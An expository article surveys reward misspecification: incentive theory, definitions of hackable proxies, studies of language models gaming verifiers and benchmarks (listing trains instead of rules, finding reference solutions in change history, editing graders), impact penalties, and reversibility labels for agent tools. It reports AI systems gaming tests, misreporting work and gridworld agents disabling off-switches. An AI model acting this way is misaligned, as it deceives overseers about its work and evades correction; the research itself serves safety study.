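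Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute at its present level, so that gains in a suitably chosen proxy are gains in utility. This is difficult because the omitted attributes are many and nobody has listed them, though researchers attempt it by penalizing impact. The second is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals. Revision alone guarantees nothing, because a robot might destroy a great deal of some omitted good for a tiny gain before the next review, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. But if the robot wastes nothing and she rewards the J attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, small gains in the proxy will raise utility. Starting from 1 and 7, the help desk's manager would reward speed and stop at 4 and 4. The robot must change the world slowly relative to how often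 the person reviews the proxy, and must not stop her from changing it. Combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible state. At each review she names only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest fixed.

In the model, the person sees the state itself at every review, so she can observe everything she cares about. Her proxy is incomplete because listing all of it is too much work. But a manager who can't see y won't know when to stop rewarding x.

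### Why weak incentives can be best

Economists had studied the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and drill whatever the tests covered.

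In their model of a building contractor, some of the work is measurable, such as finishing on time, and some is not, such as courtesy and attention to detail. The contractor cares only about the total hours worked, not how they are divided, and is willing to work a certain number without a bonus. The job is worthless to the homeowner if the unmeasurable part gets no attention. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on finishing early pay more than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor neglects detail entirely and the job is worthless. The best contract is a fixed wage, because the contractor then has no reason to prefer one kind of work and is willing to divide the hours as the homeowner asks.

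That is an extreme case. More generally, for a worker who is indifferent to risk and does some of both kinds of work, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the marginal benefits of measured and unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how much the marginal cost of one task rises with extra work on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of unmeasured work rises as the worker does more of it. If both benefits are 1 and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best rate is 0.5. If the ratio is −0.5, because measured work makes unmeasured work easier, the best rate is 1.5. So strong incentives are sometimes best under this theory. If pupils discuss books better once they read fluently, for example, their teacher should perhaps get a large bonus for reading scores.

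Holmstrom and Milgrom find some support for their theory in fast food. Franchise owners keep at least 90% of their sales, while the managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive on sales or profit. A manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that belongs to someone else. The pattern doesn't rule out other explanations.

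*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) treats training an AI system against a reward model as a precise instance of this problem. Employers usually can't see how a performance measure responds to each kind of effort, but developers can inspect a reward model. The paper therefore derives an index meant to predict, before deployment, which qualities training will distort. It also argues that the problem worsens without bound as agents gain tools, because the number of qualities that matter grows combinatorially while evaluation grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. This argument depends heavily on the number of important qualities growing that fast. If most combinations of tools raise no new concern, an evaluator can cover a shrinking share of them and still catch nearly everything important.

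The fixed wage works because the contractor does some good work even when their pay doesn't depend on it. A language model starts with the habits its earlier training gave it, and a reward that ignores those habits does nothing to preserve them. The closest equivalent of a weak incentive is to stop training early or limit how much it can change the model. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several proposals of this kind.

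### What makes a proxy hackable

At the help desk, the score and the value rank the even split and all effort on x in opposite orders. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Joar Skalse and colleagues, uses such reversals to define when reward functions are *hackable*. A policy π has average proxy reward J₁(π) and average true reward J₂(π). The two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

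Whether a proxy can be hacked depends on which policies are available. In the house with three rooms, suppose every room is worth 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, not the kitchen. If the robot can only pick a fixed set of rooms, the pair is unhackable, because no change that raises the proxy lowers the true reward. If the robot can also randomise, it could clean the attic half the time and nothing else, which earns 0.5 on both measures. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from the kitchen to the randomised policy therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the pair is now hackable.

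Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over all policies, including those that randomise, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Over a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some proxy is always unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. But a small change in the true reward can make a proxy hackable. A proxy of 1 for each room is safe when the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not when the last is worth 3, because the first two together are then worth less than the third alone and the proxy still ranks them higher.

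They call their definition arguably too strict, and it is, because it establishes only that a bad swap exists, and training may never make that swap. If the proxy leaves out the kitchen, a robot optimising it has no reason to stop halfway through the attic, and will clean both the attic and the bedroom, for 2 points out of 3.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) gives a looser definition, which starts from a reference policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference. Provided the correlation holds, the help desk's score is hackable relative to the even split, because maximising the score gives a true reward of 2.83 and the even split gives 4. It isn't hackable relative to a desk that spends everything on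 y, since that desk's true reward is also 2.83. This definition is closer to what a developer wants to know, which is whether optimising the proxy leaves things worse than before.

### When score and value rise together

The theorems assume that the optimiser reaches the bad trades. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) studies what happens before that point, treating the score as a measure of the true goal with some error. If extreme errors are rare enough compared with extreme successes, the highest scores still come from good outcomes. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, because the top scores increasingly belong to outcomes with large errors.

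Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested this in a setting where they could calculate the true quality of every answer. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, citing the features of the request that mattered. They trained it for 150 steps on various flawed scores, with these results:

- One score rewarded the model for citing enough features to settle the decision, and ignored padding. It reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features where three decided the matter.
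- Another could not tell certain related features apart. True quality nevertheless rose to 0.844 in one run, about as high as in one of two runs trained on the exact measure (0.838 and 0.905).
- A score that checked only the final decision reached its maximum almost at once. The model then had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps, and true quality ended at 0.714, hardly different from the start.

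The harmful score ranked the worse of two explanations higher in about 21% of test pairs, while the harmless score did so in about 3%. An incomplete score can therefore be a good target if it rarely reverses the order of the model's possible answers. Padding reduced true quality in all ten replication runs, by a statistically clear margin in seven, but the size of the loss varied and the researchers could not explain why.

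The starting point also matters. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program called a verifier checks each answer and rewards those that pass. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, simulated this with a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. When 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

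Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). Their analysis shows that this share falls when p times the rate at which q rises exceeds (1 − q) times the rate at which p rises. In the 30% case, stopping early would have kept most of the benefit, but the reward was still rising, so it couldn't be used to tell when to stop.

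### Specification gaming with the verifier intact

In specification gaming, the score usually leaves out part of the task itself. The classic case is OpenAI's simulated robot hand, which people rewarded when it only appeared to grasp an object. Programs now do much of this judging, and they miss things too.

Moya and colleagues deliberately used a verifier that checked only part of each answer. They gave Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, sequences of digits to replace according to rules. An answer was correct only if every replacement was right, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a correct ending but mistakes earlier on, so copying the hint always passed. The model first learned from examples, then went through 20 rounds of reinforcement learning. Of the examples, 30% were correct, 30% were copied hints and 40% were failures. On new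 prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the trained model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

The correct answers nearly vanished even though the verifier gives full marks to both kinds. The probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, so any increase for one kind has to come from others, much as effort spent on speed at the help desk is not available for quality. Each accepted error strengthens the tendency that produced it, and this effect grows as such errors make up more of the accepted answers. A change that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also make copied hints even more likely.

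The researchers prove that the training record cannot reveal that some accepted answers are wrong, because it would look the same if they were all correct. They added audits, which check whether an accepted answer is correct, and adjusted training to steer the model away from the errors found. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. These figures come from a toy task in which the model had already learned the trick from examples, so they are weak evidence of how often such collapses occur elsewhere.

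Larger models find gaps in the score that nobody put there on purpose. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff, Delfosse and colleagues gave models 1,000 puzzles about trains, where the model had to find a rule such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The usual verifier checks only whether the answer puts each train in the right group, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains one by one. To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails.

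GPT-5 gave such lists for 4 puzzles and GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in that family, for 368. None of the models that the researchers classed as trained without RLVR gave any. The researchers conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5 nano accounts for nearly three quarters of all the cases, two of the three Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR showed none, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

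With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini went from producing no lists as shortcuts to producing more than 80. It also got better at finding real rules, and its success rate on the hardest puzzles rose from 8% to 44%.

Their training experiment is better evidence about causes. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the usual verifier and one with the verifier that renames the trains. In the first run, the rewards from the two verifiers separated around step 250 and ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the second, they stayed together. The stricter verifier's reward levelled off in the first run rather than collapsing, as correctness had in the digit task. This is probably because models mostly produce lists on puzzles they would otherwise fail, so the lists replace more failures than real rules.

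Gaps of this kind are common in the tasks that developers use to train and test agents. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, audited 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks and found ways to pass 409 of them (22%) without doing the work. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used test of command-line work, they found ways to pass 47 of 89 tasks. They told three leading models to look for exploits but did not show them the verifiers' code. The audit therefore measures how many tasks can be exploited, not how often a model exploits one unasked.

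Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 ordinary passing runs. They distinguish *unearned* passes, where the verifier accepted work that did not solve the task as intended, from *violations*, where there is also evidence that the agent deliberately exploited the scoring or misrepresented its work. In many violations, the agent found the reference solution in the project's change history. The tests still ran as written but could not show where the solution had come from.

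On SWEBench Pro, a coding benchmark, violations rose steeply and then fell:

| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Newest model examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6-Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

These are shares of the tasks each model passed, and the models ran under different conditions, including different access to the network. A model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, which removes the task from that model's count. Luo and colleagues checked this for Anthropic's models and found that Fable 5 had violations on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so most of the fall is real. More capable models do not inevitably game the score more, at least on this benchmark.

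Repairing the tasks takes longer. Luo and colleagues found that blocking a recorded exploit could leave another way to reach the same solution. Zeng and colleagues had one model attack a task's verifier and another repair it, over many rounds. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, Claude Opus 5's attempts to pass by cheating initially succeeded 69.9% of the time. Moving the verifier to a separate environment, where the agent could not edit tests or graders directly, reduced this to 30.1%, and the rounds of repair reduced it to 12.1%. Honest attempts succeeded 91.2% of the time, compared with 93.1% before. However, when Opus 5 could read the repaired verifier's code, it still cheated successfully in 63.1% of attempts.

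## Side effects and penalties on impact

A list of penalties covers only the side effects somebody thought to include, just as repairing a verifier closes only the exploits somebody has found. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room and penalizes it for breaking the vase or scratching the floor. The robot may still unplug the freezer, which isn't on the list. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) relates this difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged.

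An *impact measure* penalises an agent for changing the world or its own future options, whatever the change is. It is an attempt to avoid having to list the things the agent shouldn't disturb. If it worked, it would protect even the things nobody thought to list.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) is about very powerful systems. An AI told to filter spam could shut down the internet, but if it also had to leave the world much as it was, it could do no more than filter some messages. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives a more everyday reason for limiting impact, taken from earlier work. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large arbitrary change will probably make things worse.

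### Change compared with what?

Most proposals have the form that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) set out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. At each step the agent receives

r − λ · d(s; s′),

where r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has reached, s′ is a *baseline* state and d measures how far s deviates from s′. The number λ sets the price of change. It should be high enough that the agent walks round a vase in its path, but low enough that the agent still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

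The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. This works if only the agent changes the world. In one of the 2018 test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer, who eats it if it arrives. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. This is called *interference*.

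An *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Now suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets 50 points for lifting it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every remaining step. Say the penalty is 2 points per step and 18 steps remain. If the agent rescues the vase and leaves it alone, it ends with 50 − 36 = 14 points. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks after 3 steps, it ends with 50 − 6 = 44. The agent therefore scores higher by undoing the visible result of its own work, which is known as *offsetting*.

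*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent incurs no further penalty and has nothing to offset.

However, a one-step comparison misses delayed harm. When an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase breaks, doing nothing at that step would not have saved it. The usual fix is to simulate two futures, one in which the agent acts now and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from now on, and to penalize the agent for the difference. This requires a world model that can predict the breakage.

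Some offsetting is also desirable. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With simulated futures, the stepwise method penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. After that, a broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Closing the door does reduce the penalty under the inaction baseline, because the vase would have survived if the agent had stayed at home.

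Closing the door undoes a step taken to complete the task, whereas putting the rescued vase back on the belt undoes what the task was meant to achieve. Lindner and colleagues suggested that a causal graph could distinguish the two cases by marking what follows from reaching the goal. But someone would have to supply the graph, and many tasks have no single goal state. Another option is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues objected that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent ignore harm in the finished state, and that ongoing reward gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. They considered the problem unsolved.

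### Measuring the change

One way to measure deviation is by how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. This measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. If a cooking task requires breaking an egg, the agent would receive no additional penalty for setting fire to the kitchen.

*Relative reachability* counts how many options the agent has lost. Let R(s; x) be 1 if the agent can eventually get from state s to state x, and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.) With N states in all, the deviation is

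d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over all states x.

A robot starts in the top left cell of a room with two rows and three columns. The goal is the top right cell, and a vase stands between them. The robot gains 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes 2 steps and breaks the vase, while the detour through the bottom row takes 4.

The robot can be in any of five cells while the vase is intact and in any of six once it has broken, so there are 11 states. All 11 are reachable at the start. After the vase breaks, the five states with an intact vase can no longer be reached, so d = 5/11, or about 0.45. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot receives this penalty once.

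| Route | Task score | Total with λ = 3 | Total with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, breaks the vase | 8 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Detour | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The robot spares the vase whenever λ is above 4.4. Nobody had to tell it that vases are valuable.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces the count of states with a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could still collect for goal i, with later rewards discounted, if it took action a now. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, Turner and colleagues define

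penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and give the agent its task reward minus λ · penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅). The division stops the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and that if the robot waits, it could still earn 8, 6 and 6 points for them. Stepping onto the vase would change these to 8, 0 and 7, because the robot could no longer arrange flowers but would be slightly nearer to the third goal. The penalty is 0 + 6 + 1 = 7, which is 0.35 after dividing by 20.

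The robot is also penalised for the gain of 1 point. Turner and colleagues chose to penalise absolute changes, meaning gains as well as losses, because of how an agent might respond to shutdown. If an agent expects its operators to switch it off unless it acts, disabling the switch increases what it can attain for almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that increase. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper that penalising gains can also impede desirable change.

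The 2020 paper argues that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. The agent therefore earns a bonus based on how well it could carry out a randomly drawn future task from the state in which its current task ends. Each future task is to reach a particular state, so if the vase is broken, the agent gets no bonus for tasks that need it intact.

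This bonus alone would encourage the agent to save the sushi, since an uneaten dish allows more future tasks. The researchers therefore add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start, and give the bonus only when both agents have reached the target state. The bonus is proportional to γ^max(n, n′), where γ is the discount factor, n is the number of steps the agent needs and n′ is the number the reference agent needs. With γ = 0.9, n = 3 and n′ = 5, this gives 0.9⁵, or 0.59, which is what the agent would get if it also needed 5 steps, so reaching the state before the reference agent adds nothing. If the reference agent can't reach the state because the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent gets no bonus for reaching it either. The researchers prove that in a deterministic world doing nothing then maximises the bonus, so the bonus alone never gives the agent a reason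 to interfere. They also show that its incentives there are the same as those of relative reachability.

### What the early experiments found

Turner and colleagues tested these ideas in five gridworlds. The agent never observed the deduction for a side effect.

| What the agent should not do | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a crate into a corner | fails | passes | passes |
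| Bump into a person | fails | passes | passes |
| Disable the off-switch | fails | fails | passes |
| Rescue a vase, then put it back | passes | fails | passes |
| Stop a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | passes |

Relative reachability failed two of the five tests because it used an inaction baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on absolute changes. The AUP agent in the table had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because the benefit of disabling the switch came too late for a one-step comparison to detect.

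Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, with no reference to crates or people, and five were enough for the penalty to work. They concluded that the ability to achieve one goal is usually linked to the ability to achieve others, so preserving it for arbitrary goals tends to preserve it for the goal the designer should have specified.

The future-task method did well in small worlds. In a puzzle where the agent collects two coins and may trap two boxes on the way, an agent with no bonus trapped both boxes in every episode. An agent given a bonus for being able to return to its starting state did the same, because collecting a coin had already made returning impossible. The exact future-task method trapped none, and a neural network that approximated it trapped 0.53 boxes on average. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and the approximation trapped 1.04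 on average.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a harder test. Its worlds build on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so one careless move can set off a spreading pattern. According to the paper, existing impact measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks with a single randomly generated auxiliary goal. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

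These results show that a penalty can work without a list of forbidden outcomes. They are weaker evidence that it can work when the designer can't observe the harm. In the 2018 experiments, the researchers tried eight values of λ for each penalty and kept the one that performed best on the hidden true score. That is a fair way to compare designs, but a designer who had the true score could train on it instead.

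### Protection for things nobody thought of

The claim that an impact penalty protects things the designer never considered rests on three premises:

- The harm changes the state as the agent represents it, or changes how well the agent could pursue the auxiliary goals.
- The baseline is itself harmless.
- Larger changes are generally worse.

In the two-by-three room, the penalty worked because each state included whether the vase was intact. If the representation contains only the robot's position, there are six states, and all six remain reachable after the vase breaks, so d = 0. The direct route then scores 8 and the detour 6 at every value of λ. Raising λ doesn't make the robot more careful with the vase, although it does make it more cautious about everything in its representation.

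The random goals in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds do not avoid this problem. Each goal gave every state a random value between 0 and 1, so two states that differed only in the position of the crate almost always had different values. Nobody told the agent that the crate mattered, but the designers included it in the state. A random goal defined only over the robot's position would not depend on the vase. The experiments therefore support the narrower claim that the penalty can protect a variable whose *value* nobody specified, provided that the variable is represented in the state.

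The penalty can still give an omitted variable some protection if damaging it limits what the robot can do later. If the shards stopped the robot from ever returning to the middle cell, one of the six positions would become unreachable and the deviation would be 1/6. The robot would then spare the vase for any λ above 12. The penalty would also count spilt paint that made the floor impassable. But deleting a photograph or frightening a child might not affect anything the robot could do later, so the penalty might not count either one.

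Armstrong and Levinstein's answer is to include millions or even billions of variables, as varied as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. For each combination of values, the AI compares the probability if its operators turn it on with the probability if they don't, and its penalty is the largest difference. The variables need only be so numerous and varied that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing some of them; they don't have to be valuable or even precisely measured.

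That argument is reasonable for takeover, which would have effects almost everywhere, but it doesn't apply to a broken vase in one office, which would leave Dhaka and Shanghai unchanged. Armstrong and Levinstein say the purpose is to catch an AI before it makes sweeping changes. They also warn that some variables must be excluded, such as the AI's own electricity consumption, which would show only that the AI was on.

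Too much detail can also be a problem. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic world almost any action changes the fine details, so an agent that represents all of them is penalized for almost anything it does. If the penalty weight λ is high, the agent does nothing, and if it is low, the agent may cause real harm. Coarser variables reduce the problem but can leave out details that matter. An advanced system may also revise its own representation to predict better, and then the designer no longer controls what the penalty covers.

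In another proposal, Armstrong and Levinstein measure impact by how much evidence an observer would need, perhaps fifty years later, to tell that the AI had ever been active. They give the example of a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no surviving record and probably had little impact. This may be a good measure of influence on the present, but it is a poor guide to harm. If someone had made that Londoner's life miserable, the misery would still have mattered even if no trace of it remained. The measure would also give an AI a reason to leave less evidence.

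A similar incentive arises when the "state" in the formula is really an observation. Unlike the conveyor-belt agent, an agent penalized this way doesn't have to restore the actual state. If a robot breaks a vase and stands the front half up facing the camera, the image returns to its baseline and the penalty stops, just as it would if the robot had repaired the vase.

### Unsafe baselines and harmless changes

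Doing nothing is a safe default for a cleaning robot but not for a driver. On a winding road, a driver who stops acting at almost any point will crash. As the 2018 paper notes, this means that under the stepwise baseline the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash. A baseline of inaction from the start has the same problem if the agent took over a moving car.

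Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to represent a safe policy, but the 2020 paper says it need only represent what would happen by default, since the agent does not cause those outcomes. This is a sensible way to assign blame for the sushi, but it is less convincing for a driver, whose job is to prevent the default outcome. A baseline such as "follow the road" would help, but the designer would again have to specify part of the task.

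The premise that larger changes are worse fails in Lindner and colleagues' example of a chemical plant, whose controller is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste. If two processes have the same output, but one releases a tonne of toxic waste and the other releases 3 tonnes of oxygen, the toxic process scores higher at every positive penalty weight λ. The penalty would also discourage the controller from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. Auxiliary goals can distinguish toxic waste from oxygen if the designer chooses goals that depend on the difference, but the designer must then specify what matters, as before.

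Chaotic effects also complicate impact penalties. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, which leads the voter to swing a close election. They argue that this should not count as high impact because the AI could not have predicted it, so they compare probabilities rather than single outcomes. But this approach penalizes a system for more consequences as its predictions improve. Lindner and colleagues do not want to weaken those predictions, since the system needs them to avoid harm, so they want a penalty that treats a hurricane differently from a mere change in the weather.

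Choosing λ by trial is also risky. The obvious method is to start with λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might have no effect and the next might skip the safe range entirely, if there is one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This improves on guessing, but calibration can only account for outcomes detected as undesirable.

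*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, found serious problems even in defining low impact. It recommends that researchers state which part of the problem a proposed solution assumes is already solved. Most of these measures assume that the representation is already solved.

### Penalties on beliefs about hidden states

An agent that can't see the whole state may still have beliefs about it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses this to extend AUP to partly hidden worlds. Let b be the assistant's probability distribution over states before it acts, and b′ its prediction afterwards, which also takes account of any reply from the human. With k auxiliary functions uᵢ, each between 0 and 1, the penalty is

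(1/k) · Σ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|,

where E_b[uᵢ] is the average of uᵢ under the belief b.

Suppose a robot is about to throw out a bag that has a 20% chance of containing a working phone, and the bag is the only place a phone could be. The only auxiliary function is 1 when the room contains a working phone and 0 otherwise. Throwing out the bag lowers the function's expected value from 0.2 to 0, so the penalty is 0.2. This gives the robot a reason to be careful with a phone it has never seen. The original formula would give it that reason only if the state were fully known.

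But the penalty depends on the robot's own beliefs. If the robot is certain that the bag holds only sweet wrappers, the penalty is zero whatever the bag contains. The penalty is also zero if no auxiliary function depends on the phone. Nayebi requires the functions to be diverse but doesn't specify which ones to use.

The formula also assumes that doing nothing leaves the state exactly as it is. This is false on a conveyor belt, where the formula would penalize the assistant for changes that were going to happen anyway. It may also penalize the assistant for learning something, because a human's reply can change the assistant's beliefs about the room while the room stays the same.

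In Nayebi's design, the impact penalty is one of five separate objectives. It has less weight than waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, but more than the ordinary task. Nayebi proves that in a one-step game every optimal policy incurs zero impact penalty. The proof assumes that a truthful message with zero penalty is always available, and substitutes it for the message of any policy with a positive penalty. Few useful actions would have a penalty of exactly zero, since throwing out almost any bag slightly lowers the chance that the room contains a phone.

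For longer interactions, Nayebi bounds the probability of a violation in terms of errors in the learned objectives and in planning. The bound is useful only if someone can estimate those errors, and Nayebi acknowledges that the remaining risk lies in data coverage and evaluation quality.

### Undoing what a language-model agent has done

Language-model agents act by calling software tools, which makes the effects of their actions easier to identify. A gridworld agent has to work out what its movements will change, but a tool's maker can declare that the tool deletes a file or sends a message. In late 2026, researchers therefore tried to label tools by their effects rather than compute a penalty over all states.

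*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) sorts tools into four types: those that only compute, those that read, those that make correctable changes, and those that are destructive. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it. An agent must get the user's confirmation before any destructive call. A program can check this by comparing the record of calls with the tools' declarations, without a human or AI judge.

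Before training, the small model Qwen3-4B deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times on the test tasks. Training on examples of good conduct raised its success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never used. The habit of asking for confirmation carried over only partly to the new tools, and the researchers suggest that the model had attached it to particular tool names. Adding the declared effects to the tool descriptions made only a small difference.

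Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes and have drafted labels for 536 tools:

| Class | What recovery would take | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | nothing, because the tool has no outside effect | 333 |
| R1 | the agent can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 |
| R2 | a known further step gives an acceptable equivalent at limited cost | 18 |
| R3 | a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
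| R4 | nothing would suffice, as when information has reached outsiders | 115 |

By default, their system asks for approval before any call in the last three classes. A call counts as R1 only if someone has saved the full earlier state, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup meets only the first condition.

Their experiments give a practical version of the sushi problem. An agent edited a file, and a later edit changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy returned the file to its exact starting contents but erased the later edit in all four test files. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the later one. Similarly, deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row added since. Restoring the file and deleting the table were both perfect recoveries when measured against the starting state.

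They also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs, some of which contained attacks. A simple rule requiring approval before any write would have stopped 18 of the 29 attack actions they could identify. Their own guard would have stopped all 29, with only nine more approval requests than the simple rule across 1,209 harmless runs (1,904 against 1,895). The guard caught the other 11 because it treated a web request as a possible leak once the agent had read data. If fetching a page counts only as reading, the guard also stops just 18.

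The labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of 148 labels matched the draft and 67 were higher. Many of the differences were about whether an outsider might observe the change or who could reverse it. In one case, the AI had rated a browser's search tool as having no effect, overlooking an option to save the output to a file. Under that label, the system would not have asked for approval before the agent wrote the file.

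## Harms that a truthful record leaves out

A guard that checks an agent's tool calls works from a list of those calls, which can be accurate and still leave out things that matter. The robot that threw out a phone along with the sweet wrappers accurately logged that the floor was cleared. A record like this may omit how a result came about, what happened to people outside the system, or how the system behaves when it isn't being recorded.

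### Two refunds and one database

A customer asks an online shop to refund a pair of $120 boots. The shop's rules require its agent to check a customer's identity before changing an order. One agent asks for the email address and postcode on the account and issues the refund once they match the stored ones. Another agent issues the refund without checking. The customer is genuine, so both refunds are correct, and in both cases the final database shows that the boots were returned and $120 was paid to the original card. An evaluator who sees only that database has to give both agents the same score.

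The missing check matters partly because of other customers. Suppose 10 callers in 1,000 are impostors who each want $120 on a gift card, and the check stops 9 of them. An agent that runs the check loses $120, while one that skips it loses $1,200. A score based on final databases would show this difference only if some of the simulated customers were impostors. So when a step is purely a precaution, testing a wider range of cases can replace inspecting the procedure.

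That doesn't work for every step. Suppose the agent also reads the customer's old messages about a medical condition, which have nothing to do with the boots. Reading them doesn't change the database, and perhaps it has no later consequences. Many customers would still object to the reading itself, rather than to its outcome.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two kinds of principle for deciding whether a distribution of goods is just. Under an *end-state principle*, the answer depends on the distribution's structure, such as how equal it is, while under a *historical principle* it depends on how the distribution came about. Nozick gives the example of people in prison for murder or war crimes. To decide whether their small share of society's goods is just, we ask what they did, which we could not learn from a list of what everyone now has.

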